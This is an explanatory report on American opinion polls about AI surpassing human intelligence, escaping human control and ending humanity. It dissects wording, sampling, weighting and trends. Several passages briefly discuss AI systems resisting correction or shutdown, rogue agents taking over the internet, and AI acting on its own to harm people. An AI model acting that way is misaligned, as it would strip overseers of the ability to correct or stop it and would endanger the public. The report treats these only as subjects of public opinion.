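# American beliefs that AI will surpass human intelligence and escape human control

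## What do these polls measure?

Polling organisations in the United States regularly ask adults what they expect from artificial intelligence (AI), including whether it will become smarter than people and whether humans could lose control of it. News coverage often presents the answers alongside those on whether AI could end the human race, which blurs three separate questions into one story about public fear of AI.

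AI has improved over the period these polls cover. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in his mid-2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. He reports similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. So people who answer these polls in late 2026 are judging, knowingly or not, systems that already outdo most people at some kinds of mental work.

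### Three separate claims

"Smarter than people" can mean anything from human-level AI, which could do most mental or economic tasks about as well as a typical person, to superintelligence, which would be much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The polling company YouGov uses the phrase "more intelligent than people" and leaves respondents to decide how much more intelligent, and at which tasks.

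Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems that act against their wishes. Greater intelligence does not cause this by itself, since a system could outperform every human at law and medicine and still stop when its operators told it to. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the outcome depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see its inner workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei sells such models and has a reason to present the danger as manageable, but even if that view is too optimistic, concluding that smarter AI will escape control requires further premises about what the system would try to do and what people would let it access. There are serious arguments for those premises, but a respondent can accept that AI will be smarter than humans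 without having heard them.

People can also lose control of something that isn't smart at all. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself across the early internet faster than he could stop it.

Losing control of AI would not necessarily lead to extinction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that rogue AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. That would be a very grave loss of control, but everyone could survive it. People could survive even a takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity. Extinction could also happen without any loss of control. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists misuse, meaning harm by people who use AI as a tool, separately from loss of control,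 and gives bioterrorism as an example. Someone who fears an engineered plague might tell a pollster that AI could end humanity while expecting every AI system to keep obeying its user.

A person can think AI will very likely surpass human intelligence and still think it unlikely to cause human extinction. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will become smarter than people, a 30% chance that humans would then lose control of it, and a 20% chance that this would then kill everyone. Her probability of extinction by this route is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or just under 5%. Her neighbour agrees about the 80% but puts each of the later steps at 90%, which gives about 65%. Both would tell a pollster that smarter AI is very likely, and the pollster couldn't tell from that answer alone which of them expects extinction.

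### Likelihood, worry and priority

What a poll measures depends on whether respondents are asked about likelihood, worry or government priorities. In a poll of 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". In the same poll, YouGov asked how concerned respondents were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Respondents rated how important various aims, including keeping AI under human control, should be in the US government's approach to AI.

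How worried people say they are about extinction depends on how likely they think it is, how bad they think it would be, and probably their temperament. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred may therefore be more worried than someone who puts it at one in five. This report uses "extinction concern" for how worried a person says they are and "extinction likelihood" for how probable they say extinction is. YouGov's question measures only extinction concern.

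Ratings of importance are an even weaker measure of what people expect. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, but people can give that rating without expecting to lose control. Airline passengers who think a crash is almost impossible still want the government to take air safety seriously. The respondents also did not have to choose among aims, and about as many gave the same rating to protecting workers. A high figure therefore shows broad approval of an aim but is weak evidence of what people would give up for it.

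*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The review draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority of the questions concern what people think.

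### How answers become a percentage

In YouGov's spring poll, 45% of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race. That figure is a topline, the share of all respondents who gave a certain answer to one question. It depends on several decisions.

Polls differ in how they choose whom to ask. YouGov uses an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys. AP-NORC uses a probability sample from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, so each person in the population has a known chance of being selected. But Pew Research Center notes that nobody knows how likely a selected person is to join such a panel, or to answer surveys after joining.

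The people who answer never match the country exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If a sample has too few young men, each young man in it counts for more than one person. YouGov weighted its spring sample by age, race, education and past vote, among other things, until the totals matched national figures. The weights averaged one but ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent's answers counted almost a hundred times as much as another's.

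Weighting increases the margin of error. For a random sample of *n* people and a share near one half, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or 3.0 points for 1,099 people. If a pollster repeated a properly random poll many times, the estimate plus or minus its margin would contain the answer a census would give about 95 times in 100. Uneven weights make a sample behave like a smaller one, and a standard approximation divides *n* by 1 + *s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights. YouGov's was 0.809, so its 1,099 respondents carried about as much information as 664 equally weighted ones. That raises the margin to 3.8 points, the figure YouGov published.

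That interpretation assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel is not. For an opt-in panel, the margin holds only if weighting has removed every relevant difference between people who join survey panels and people who don't. For both kinds of sample, the margin leaves out errors from badly worded questions.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of sample matters. In June and July 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all, and compared the results with known facts about the population. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports the finding in its title. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random sampling is no longer a good guide to a survey's accuracy. Pew runs one of the probability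 panels it tested, and Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, a survey firm that uses both methods, so both have a stake in the dispute. There is also no official record to check beliefs about the future of AI against, so the size of the error on these questions is unknown. A gap of a few points between an opt-in poll and a probability poll is therefore weak evidence of anything. It is safer to compare polls from the same organisation with the same wording.

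When YouGov (2025) asked the same extinction question a year earlier, 37% were very or somewhat concerned, with a margin of error of 4 points. The margin of error for the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(4² + 3.8²), or about 5.5 points. The eight-point rise exceeds this, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

Results also depend on how a poll handles people who are unsure. In the spring 2026 poll, 18% of respondents chose "not sure" on the extinction question. Excluding them from the percentages would raise the concerned share from 45% to a 55% majority, although nobody had changed their mind. Leaving the option out of the questionnaire would have a different effect, because some of the unsure would pick a side, and nobody knows which. The other answers offered also matter. Annenberg Public Policy Center's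 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a topline report on two waves of a probability-based panel, shows that hardly anyone was unsure about new data centers in their area, but a quarter or more chose the middle answer, "neither". On whether the federal government or the states should lead in regulating AI, where the report shows no middle answer, 33% were unsure. Annenberg includes unsure respondents in its percentages.

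A crosstab is a table that breaks down the answers to one question by group or by the answers to another question. The groups are small, so their margins of error are wide. YouGov's spring sample included 209 people aged 65 or over, and if their weights varied as much as everyone else's, the margin for that group is close to nine points.

Crosstabs are also the only way to learn whether the same people hold two opinions. In YouGov's poll, 54% said that AI already is more intelligent than people or is at least somewhat likely to become so, and 45% were concerned about extinction. These groups might not overlap at all, since they add up to 99%, or the 54% might include everyone who was concerned. A crosstab of the two questions would show what share of the 54% were also concerned about extinction, which could be anywhere from zero to 83%. YouGov's published crosstabs can't narrow that range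 because they break answers down by traits such as age, party and income.

### What respondents may have had in mind

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and for the first time large numbers of people were knowingly using AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on AI laboratories in an open letter to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked respondents whether they supported such a pause, after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". That May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

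More warnings came in September 2026. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI's threat to humanity. On September 12 Amodei published the essay calling for slower development, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. David Sacks, a former Trump official quoted by Berkowitz, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government and said that otherwise the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". President Trump also objected to a slowdown, arguing that China would gain.

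YouGov finished its spring poll more than five months before Amodei's essay, and AP-NORC began interviewing twelve days after it. If the two polls give different impressions of the public mood, the cause may be the news, the type of question, or the sample.

Some of the ideas people bring to these questions are much older than current AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern is losing work to self-driving trucks. On control, he brought up the 1984 film "Terminator", "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

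## How many Americans think AI will become smarter than people?

In the most recent poll, from spring 2026, a little over half of adult citizens told YouGov that AI already is more intelligent than people (10%) or is very likely (20%) or somewhat likely (24%) to become so. Another 27% thought it unlikely, and 19% were not sure. YouGov has asked this question in the same words every spring since 2023, so the results can be compared from year to year.

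### The same question, four times

| YouGov poll | Respondents | "It already is" | Very or somewhat likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 6% | 57% | 63% |
| March 2024 | 1,073 | 14% | 44% | 58% |
| March 2025 | 1,132 | 13% | 47% | 60% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 10% | 44% | 54% |

The first row comes from a very large poll that YouGov (2023) ran on April 3, 2023. The answers are grouped as in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group updated until January 2024. In the 2023 poll, 23% thought AI was unlikely to become smarter than people. That share was about the same in March 2025, at 24%, and slightly higher in 2026.

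The share of Americans who think AI has become smarter than people, or probably will, fell by nine points between 2023 and 2026, while AI models improved a great deal. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The 2023 poll had more than 20,000 respondents, which gives it a margin of error of around one point, and the margin for the difference between the two years is about four points.

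The latest drop, from 60% to 54%, is less certain because it barely exceeds the 5.5-point margin for comparing those two polls. Each total also adds up three rounded percentages, so the true gap could be a little smaller. The stronger answers moved more clearly. Between 2025 and 2026, "very likely" fell from 25% to 20%, and "not likely at all" rose from 9% to 14%. The margins for these changes are smaller, about 4.6 and 3.5 points, because margins shrink as a share moves away from one half (the 0.25 in the usual formula becomes *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share). Both changes are just large enough to exceed their margins. But they are also the largest of six possible changes, and the largest of six will fairly often exceed its margin by chance. Concern about extinction rose by eight points in the same year, so that concern and the belief that AI will become smarter than people can move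 in opposite directions.

Earlier questions in a poll can affect how people answer later ones, even when the wording is identical. In April 2023 the question about intelligence was part of a three-question poll, as YouGov explained later that month, so at most two other questions came before it. In the published questionnaire for the March 2025 poll, it comes seventh, after questions about how people feel about AI, what effects they expect, how far they trust it and how much regulation they want. YouGov conducted that poll online from March 5 to 7 among members of its opt-in panel. The weights were more uneven than in 2026, with a standard deviation of 0.921, so the 1,132 respondents provided about as much information as 612 equally weighted ones.

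In 2026 this question was twenty-second in the published order. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had already compared today's AI with human professionals at 15 tasks, such as writing novels and judging court cases, and predicted how the two would compare in a decade. At 18 of the 22 tasks on the full list, more respondents rated today's AI worse than the professionals than rated it better. People who have just given AI low ratings may hesitate to say it is likely to become smarter than humans. This could account for some of the fall since 2025, but measuring how much would require an experiment that varies the question order.

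The share of Americans saying AI is already smarter than people rose from 6% in 2023 to 14% in 2024, possibly because the order of the answers changed. YouGov's 2023 results list "it already is" fifth of six, after the two "unlikely" answers, while the 2025 and 2026 results list it first. If respondents saw the answers in those orders, the change may have led more of them to choose it. Alternatively, a year of using ChatGPT and its rivals may have persuaded some people who had said "likely" that it had already happened. YouGov reported that 22% thought it very likely in March 2024, which suggests that the "likely" share had fallen. The populations also differed slightly, since YouGov sampled all adults in 2023 and only citizens afterwards.

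### How many think it has already happened?

The size of this group depends heavily on how the pollster asks. Four polls taken within about five months of one another in 2023 give figures between 6% and 28%.

YouGov's 6% is the lowest figure for how many Americans think AI is already more intelligent than people. Eleven days later Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that works on AI risk among other causes, asked the same question with a longer scale of answers. It found that 10% thought AI was already more intelligent, and about two thirds, including that 10%, thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become so. An Axios/Morning Consult poll that August, also in AI Impacts' list, found that 22% thought AI was smarter than humans, 34% thought humans were smarter, and 16% called them equal. The highest figure comes from an online poll of 2,052 American adults in March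 by the British research firm Public First (2023), in which 28% believed that a human-level AI already existed.

The results differ partly because some pollsters asked about AI as smart as a human, and others about AI more intelligent than people, which is a higher bar. The form of the question probably matters more. YouGov asks how likely something is to happen "eventually", which invites an answer about the future, so a respondent who says it has already happened has to go against the question's wording. Morning Consult asked directly who is smarter. The same person could easily have answered the two questions differently without changing their mind.

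### Differences between groups

Age made little difference in March 2025. Among people under 30, 60% said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, compared with 65% of those aged 30 to 44, 58% of those aged 45 to 64, and 56% of those 65 or over. A year later the figures, in the same order, were 51%, 51%, 61% and 49%. Almost the whole decline among people of working age came from those under 45. The share of under-30s who thought AI very likely to become more intelligent than people fell from 32% to 18%. Each poll had fewer than 300 respondents under 30, so the margins of error are wide, but that drop is larger than sampling error would normally produce.

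Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a report on its annual survey with Bentley University, found that young adults also became more negative about AI over that year. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who said it does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%, the largest rise in any age group. People who come to dislike AI may become less willing to credit it with intelligence. This is only a guess, because neither survey tests it and the expectation that AI will surpass people did not fall among those aged 45 to 64.

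Party has mattered even less than age. In 2025 the totals were 62% for Democrats, 60% for Republicans and 58% for independents. In 2026 they were 59%, 53% and 52%, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was well inside the margin of error. But the share of Republicans who say AI is not likely at all to become smarter than people rose from 9% in 2025 to 18% in 2026, while the share of Democrats stayed at 9%. It will take another poll to show whether this difference lasts.

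In 2025, 66% of men and 55% of women thought AI was likely to become smarter than people. About the same share of each called it unlikely, and the gap came from women being more often unsure (21%, compared with 12% of men). In 2026, 55% of men and 53% of women thought it likely.

In 2026, 14% of Americans with family incomes under $50,000 said AI was already more intelligent than people, compared with 4% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. The higher-income group was more likely to say AI was "very likely" to become so (28% to 19%), which made the combined share giving either answer almost equal in the two groups. College graduates were also slightly less likely than others to say it had already happened and more likely to call it somewhat likely.

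YouGov's published tables do not break down this question by how much people use AI. In a July 2026 YouGov poll, however, people who said they use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to say it is better than humans at answering factual questions, at complex reasoning and at creative questions. This could be because people who already think highly of AI have more reason to use it, rather than because using it changes their minds. The share of citizens who expected AI to surpass people fell between March 2025 and spring 2026, even though the share who use AI tools at least weekly rose from 28% to 37%.

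### The question about robots

YouGov has a second, older series on machine intelligence, *Robot intelligence*, in which it asks about robots. It has asked the same question twice a year, surveying between 1,001 and 1,085 adults in each of eleven waves from January 7, 2021, to December 31, 2025. Four waves took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, providing an early baseline that the question about AI lacks. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) counts the series among the few sources that follow American opinion on AI over several years.

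Respondents choose the one statement they most agree with. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) lists three statements: that "most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans", that robots will be able to do so in the future, and that they never will. Respondents can also answer "none of these" or "don't know".

Percentages from the two series aren't interchangeable. Someone who thinks a chatbot outperforms nearly everyone they know might still deny that *most robots* do, since most robots are factory arms and vacuum cleaners. This should reduce the share who answer "already". The middle statement probably attracts more people than "likely" does in the question about AI, because choosing it only requires believing that robots will be *able* to develop higher intelligence. A person who puts the chance at one in ten can't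 consistently choose "never", so they may choose the middle statement, but they would call the event not very likely in YouGov's other poll.

The word "robot" also makes people think of physical machines, films, factories and lost jobs. In 2018, according to AI Impacts, the Brookings Institution asked how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years, and 52% said very or somewhat likely. People could agree with that without thinking robots are intelligent, since a machine can take over warehouse work without understanding anything.

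The tracker is most useful for comparing one wave with another. Our World in Data also breaks the results down into four age groups, but in a poll of about 1,000 adults, a quarter of the sample has a margin of error of roughly six points even before weighting. A difference between young and old means little unless it is large or appears in many waves.

### What people think AI can do now

In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens to compare AI with humans at three kinds of question. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said it was better and 28% said it was worse. For creativity, more said AI was worse (37%) than better (25%).

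When YouGov asked whether AI thinks better or worse than the average person, a third of respondents said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. A few months earlier, only 10% had said that AI was already more intelligent than people. But thinking better than the average person is a lower bar, because some respondents will take "more intelligent than people" to mean more intelligent than all people, or than the most intelligent people.

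The rest of that poll suggests that respondents had no fixed standard for judging AI. AI led the average college professor by one point, the average computer programmer by two and the average person by four. But it led Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 15, even though most Americans belong to or lean toward one of those parties. The leads were larger because Democrats and Republicans rated each other poorly. Likewise, 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden. These answers reflect American politics much more than views of AI. Of the 14 individuals on the list, only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had more people ranking him above AI than below it. One of the 14 was "you", so more respondents ranked AI above themselves than below.

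When Gallup asked about practical services, Americans rated AI less favorably. On every task that the survey covered in both 2023 and 2026, they still thought AI did worse than people, but the share who said so fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of that shift went to "about the same" and hardly any to "better". The only exception was helping students with homework, where "better" rose from 26% to 29%. The share who said "worse" did not change for recommending whom to hire.

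The two surveys are consistent with each other. Gallup's tasks include several in which a mistake can injure or ruin someone, and people may well think AI knows more about medicine than they do and still not want medical advice from it. The surveys also compare AI with different people, since a person who gives medical advice is presumably a doctor.

YouGov has asked Americans to compare AI with "people who do these things professionally" on a list of tasks. In June 2023, it asked 2,000 citizens how AI would compare in a decade. It repeated that question in August 2025, adding one about AI's present abilities for ten of the tasks, and asked both again in spring 2026. The figures below are the shares who said AI was, or would be, much or somewhat better than the professionals.

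| Task | Now, Aug. 2025 | Now, spring 2026 | In a decade, June 2023 | In a decade, Aug. 2025 | In a decade, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 47% | 55% | 57% | 45% |
| Creating software | 29% | 34% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 26% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 22% | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Providing customer service | 15% | 18% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
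| Driving cars | 16% | 14% | 30% | 23% | 22% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 10% | 16% | 16% | 14% |

Between 2023 and 2026, opinion of what AI can do now rose slightly for most of these tasks, by amounts that sampling error could explain. Expectations for the next decade fell. For all 19 tasks on both years' lists, a smaller share in 2026 expected AI to beat the professionals within ten years. Many of the drops are small, and they are not independent evidence because the same people rated many tasks. Still, sampling error alone would rarely move all 19 in the same direction, and the ten-point drops for translation and customer service are large by themselves.

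More people were unsure in 2026, which explains a little of the decline. The share who were unsure about translation rose from 9% to 16%, but even among those who gave an opinion, the share of optimists fell from about 60% to 54%. Question order may also have played a part. In 2026 the question about the present came first, and people who have just said what AI can do today may base their predictions on that answer. In August 2025 the question about the future came first, and in June 2023 there was no question about the present.

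The two 2026 columns are also close to each other. Across all 22 tasks, the largest difference between now and a decade from now is nine points, for medical diagnosis. For translation, slightly fewer people expected AI to be better than professionals in ten years than thought it was better already, but the difference is too small to mean much. The public as a whole doesn't seem to expect the next ten years to change much about which jobs AI does better than people, which is surprising given how far AI came between 2023 and 2026.

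### Why beating people at tasks may not count as being smarter

Someone can say without contradiction that AI translates better than professional translators and that it is unlikely ever to become more intelligent than people. Pocket calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for half a century and chess programs have been unbeatable for decades, but few people regard either as a superior intelligence. The polls don't specify how to judge overall intelligence from performance on individual tasks, so respondents decide that for themselves.

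Two people can agree about what AI will be able to do and still give opposite answers when YouGov asks whether it will become more intelligent than people. Both might expect AI to surpass humans at eight tasks out of ten, but not at raising a child or settling a quarrel between friends. One thinks of intelligence as a kind of average and answers that AI will very likely become more intelligent than people. The other thinks those two abilities are the most important part of intelligence and answers "not likely at all". A pollster would record a deep disagreement about the future of AI, although the two disagree only about what "intelligence" means.

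Many people do seem to use the word in the broader sense. In Public First's 2024 report, over 40% of Americans said that a machine without feelings could not count as being as smart as a person. Only slightly more said it would need emotions to be conscious, so a large minority seems to treat the two ideas as nearly the same. Progress in mathematics or medicine would not persuade these people that AI is as smart as a person unless they also believed it could feel, and opinion on that is divided. In spring 2026, 40% told YouGov that some AI systems already are conscious or that they definitely or probably will be, 33% thought they would not be, and 27% were unsure.

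The tasks on which people rate AI lowest fit this reading. In the same poll, only 10% thought AI was now better than professionals at making complex ethical decisions, and 13% thought it would be in a decade. More than a third thought it would still be much worse by then. AI was rated about as low on therapy and stand-up comedy, and highest on translation, weather forecasting and software. Public First found the same pattern in 2024, when many respondents believed that AI models were good at mathematics and had perfect memories but were weak at common sense and at sounding sympathetic. They seemed to be describing the computers they had known for most of their lives, and Public First noted that their description was almost the reverse of the truth about chatbots at the time.

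The opposite combination is common too. In 2026 a majority thought AI would eventually surpass people or already had, but there was no task on YouGov's list at which a majority expected it to beat professionals within ten years. Someone who expects a great deal from AI over the next century may still expect very little in the next decade, and only a question that asks for a date will show this.

### When do people expect it?

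Public First asked when somebody was likely to develop an AI as smart as a human, whether a computer program or a robot. In 2023, 56% expected it by the end of the 2030s, as did 55% in 2024. Both totals include the 28% in each year who thought it had already happened, so only about a quarter of adults expected human-level AI to arrive between the poll and 2040. Everyone else expected it later or never, or didn't know. Public First also put the average answer in 2023 between 2023 and 2029, which is hard to reconcile with those totals unless the average leaves out people who gave no date.

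The two polls were taken about a year apart and agree closely, so the figures are unlikely to be sampling flukes. They are less useful as forecasts. More than a quarter of respondents said that AI was already smarter than people, while most AI researchers at the time would have said it was not, so the respondents must have had a different idea of what this meant. Many were perhaps thinking of a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

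In 2024 Public First added a question about when an AI with at least ten times human intelligence would exist. Fewer people thought this existed already and somewhat more thought it would never exist, but around half still expected it by the end of the 2040s. "Ten times human intelligence" has no agreed meaning, because intelligence has no unit of measurement. IQ scores only rank people against one another. Respondents probably took the phrase to mean "much smarter than us", so they were in effect saying when they expected superintelligence. When the same poll asked about superintelligence by name, only 23% thought it was a good idea to try to build one, and 44% said they had been unaware that leading AI laboratories were trying.

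The most careful survey of when Americans expect high-level machine intelligence predates ChatGPT. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults. According to the definition they read, which appears in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, such intelligence exists when machines can perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human" at each task. Respondents were to ignore jobs that law or custom reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury. This definition is close to what this report calls human-level AI. It also removes most of the ambiguity in YouGov's question, because it specifies which tasks count and how well machines must perform them, and does not involve feelings.

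GovAI then asked respondents for the probability that machines would reach this level by each of three dates. The median answers were 54% for 2028, 70% for 2038 and 88% for 2068. The mean for 2028 was also 54%. These figures are averages of the probabilities people gave, not the share of Americans who expect human-level AI by each date. For 2028, the middle half of respondents answered between 30% and 70%, which is closer to everyone thinking the odds are about even than to a public split between people nearly certain of opposite outcomes. Some of those answers may not be estimates, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea.

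The forecasts were decades earlier than those of AI researchers surveyed two years before. GovAI considered whether the gap arose because its definition of AI was easier to meet, but thought it did not. In a pilot study in July 2017, it had asked Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, about AI with the intelligence of an average human being. They also gave early dates, with a median probability of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037. In the main survey, the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave early dates too. Their median probability for 2028 was 50%, only slightly below everyone else's, though they were more doubtful about 2068.

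GovAI used the researchers' method to combine the public's individual forecasts into a single curve, which reached a 50% chance in 2026. In a YouGov poll that year, one in ten Americans said AI was already more intelligent than people, and more than a quarter said it was unlikely ever to be.

GovAI also asked respondents how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run if it were developed one day. About a third expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Roughly a quarter expected it to be good, 21% thought the effects would balance out, and 18% didn't know. Expecting a better outcome correlated strongly (0.69) with support for building it. Although more respondents expected harm than good, more supported building such machines (31%) than opposed it (27%), and 29% neither supported nor opposed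 it.

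## How many Americans think humans could lose control of AI?

In October 2025, 63% of American adults told YouGov that AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Most pollsters ask less direct questions, such as how worried people are about something related, whether they fear AI systems more than the people who use them, or what the government should do. The results range from about a third of adults to about four fifths, and the questions differ too much to average the results.

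### How likely people think it is

YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for the news site Yahoo between October 23 and 27, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). Respondents read five predictions about AI and rated how likely each was to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Total unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% | 36% |
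| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it anymore | 25% | 38% | 63% | 37% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 47% |

Because of rounding, some totals differ by a point from the sum of their parts. More people chose "very likely" for loss of control than for any other prediction, but only by three points. Most of the 63% chose "somewhat likely", which could mean a 30% chance to one person and 70% to another. So about a quarter of adults seem fairly confident that humans will lose control, and a larger group thinks it could well happen. People may also not hold these views firmly, since 61% called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, which is hard to reconcile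 with the other results.

YouGov did not offer "not sure" as an answer on these five items, and fewer than 1% of respondents left the one about control blank. Earlier in the same poll, YouGov did offer it when asking whether AI's effect on humanity would be positive or negative, and 13% chose it. If 13% were also unsure about control, the share who really thought loss of control was likely could be as low as 50% if every unsure person picked "likely", or about 55% if they split the same way as everyone else. The 63% therefore shouldn't be compared directly with results from polls that let people say they don't know.

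In the full wording, AI becomes "so intellectually advanced" that people can no longer control it. This combines a claim about how advanced AI will be with a claim that people will lose control of it as a result. Someone who expects people to lose control of an unintelligent program because it copies itself too fast would have to answer "unlikely" if they read the sentence strictly. The wording also sets no deadline, so a respondent who expects this to happen in three centuries gives the same answer as one who expects it next year.

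In the published questionnaire, 22 other questions about AI come before the predictions, although YouGov put some of them only to people who had used a chatbot. They cover mistaking AI-made content for something real, addiction to chatbots, and romantic or sexual relationships with them. The last one was about AI's effect on humanity, which 47% expected to be mostly negative and 10% mostly positive. People who have just said that AI will be bad for humanity may be readier to predict a disaster. But 60% of the sample then said AI would probably help with problems like cancer, so the earlier questions can't have made everyone pessimistic about all of AI's effects.

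### How worried people are

Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults conducted between July 30 and August 4, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Verasight asked respondents how concerned they were about each of several AI issues. On "AI dominating humans", 69% were concerned, 25% were not, and 5% said they were unfamiliar with the topic. Verasight recruits its panel partly by random mail and text message and partly through targeted online advertising.

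Verasight's answer options probably raised the share of people who said they were concerned. Respondents could say they were extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned, so someone who was only slightly worried had no suitable answer below "somewhat concerned", which 28% chose. YouGov's scale also includes "not very concerned". The share who were extremely or very concerned, 41%, is a safer measure of serious worry.

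The share was even higher when YouGov asked in March 2025 about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making". Of 1,132 respondents, 79% were concerned (47% very and 32% somewhat), 12% were not concerned, and 9% were not sure.

A decline in human oversight is much milder than a loss of control. If a bank stops having loan officers check its software's decisions, oversight has declined, but the bank chose this, the software did not resist, and the manager can bring the loan officers back. After a loss of control, people could not restore oversight. Oversight can also decline without AI becoming any smarter, because checking its work costs money. Someone who is very concerned about declining oversight may be thinking of an unfairly refused mortgage rather than machines escaping human control.

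Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide, with no human checking, who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% said AI should play no part in it. These are preferences about rules people could adopt now, and they are relevant to loss of control mainly because some researchers think people could lose it gradually, by handing over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back.

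The 79% is also less striking next to the other items on YouGov's list of 15 possible effects of AI. At least 64% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about each one, and the average was 76%. The decline of oversight came fifth, behind deepfakes (85%), the erosion of privacy (83%), and the manipulation of behavior and dependency on technology (both 80%). When people are asked whether each item on a list of bad things concerns them, most say yes to most of them. They don't say yes to everything, though. Only 37% of the same respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race.

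### AI systems or the people who use them

In September 2026, when warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news, two pollsters asked whether people are more afraid of what AI will do by itself (autonomous harm) or of misuse. None of the questions above shows this.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 52% of adults said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

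The one-third figure doesn't measure how many Americans worry about autonomous harm, because the question asked which danger worried them more. Someone very afraid of both, but slightly more afraid of misuse, counts among the 52%, and someone barely worried about either still counts on one side or the other. In the poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry about misuse. Since both groups are majorities, some people must worry about both. Both polls find that misuse is the more common fear, but because their questions differ, only the CBS News poll shows that most Americans also worry about autonomous harm.

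Misuse may rank first partly because it is familiar. Many people have received a fraudulent message or seen a fake video, while few have met an AI system that defied its owner. In YouGov's March 2025 poll, deepfakes caused the most concern of anything on the list, with 58% very concerned about them. But the ranking depends on which misuse a pollster names. In the same poll, fewer people were concerned about two of the most dangerous kinds of misuse, AI being used in crime (72%) and to create harmful weapons (70%), than about the decline of human oversight.

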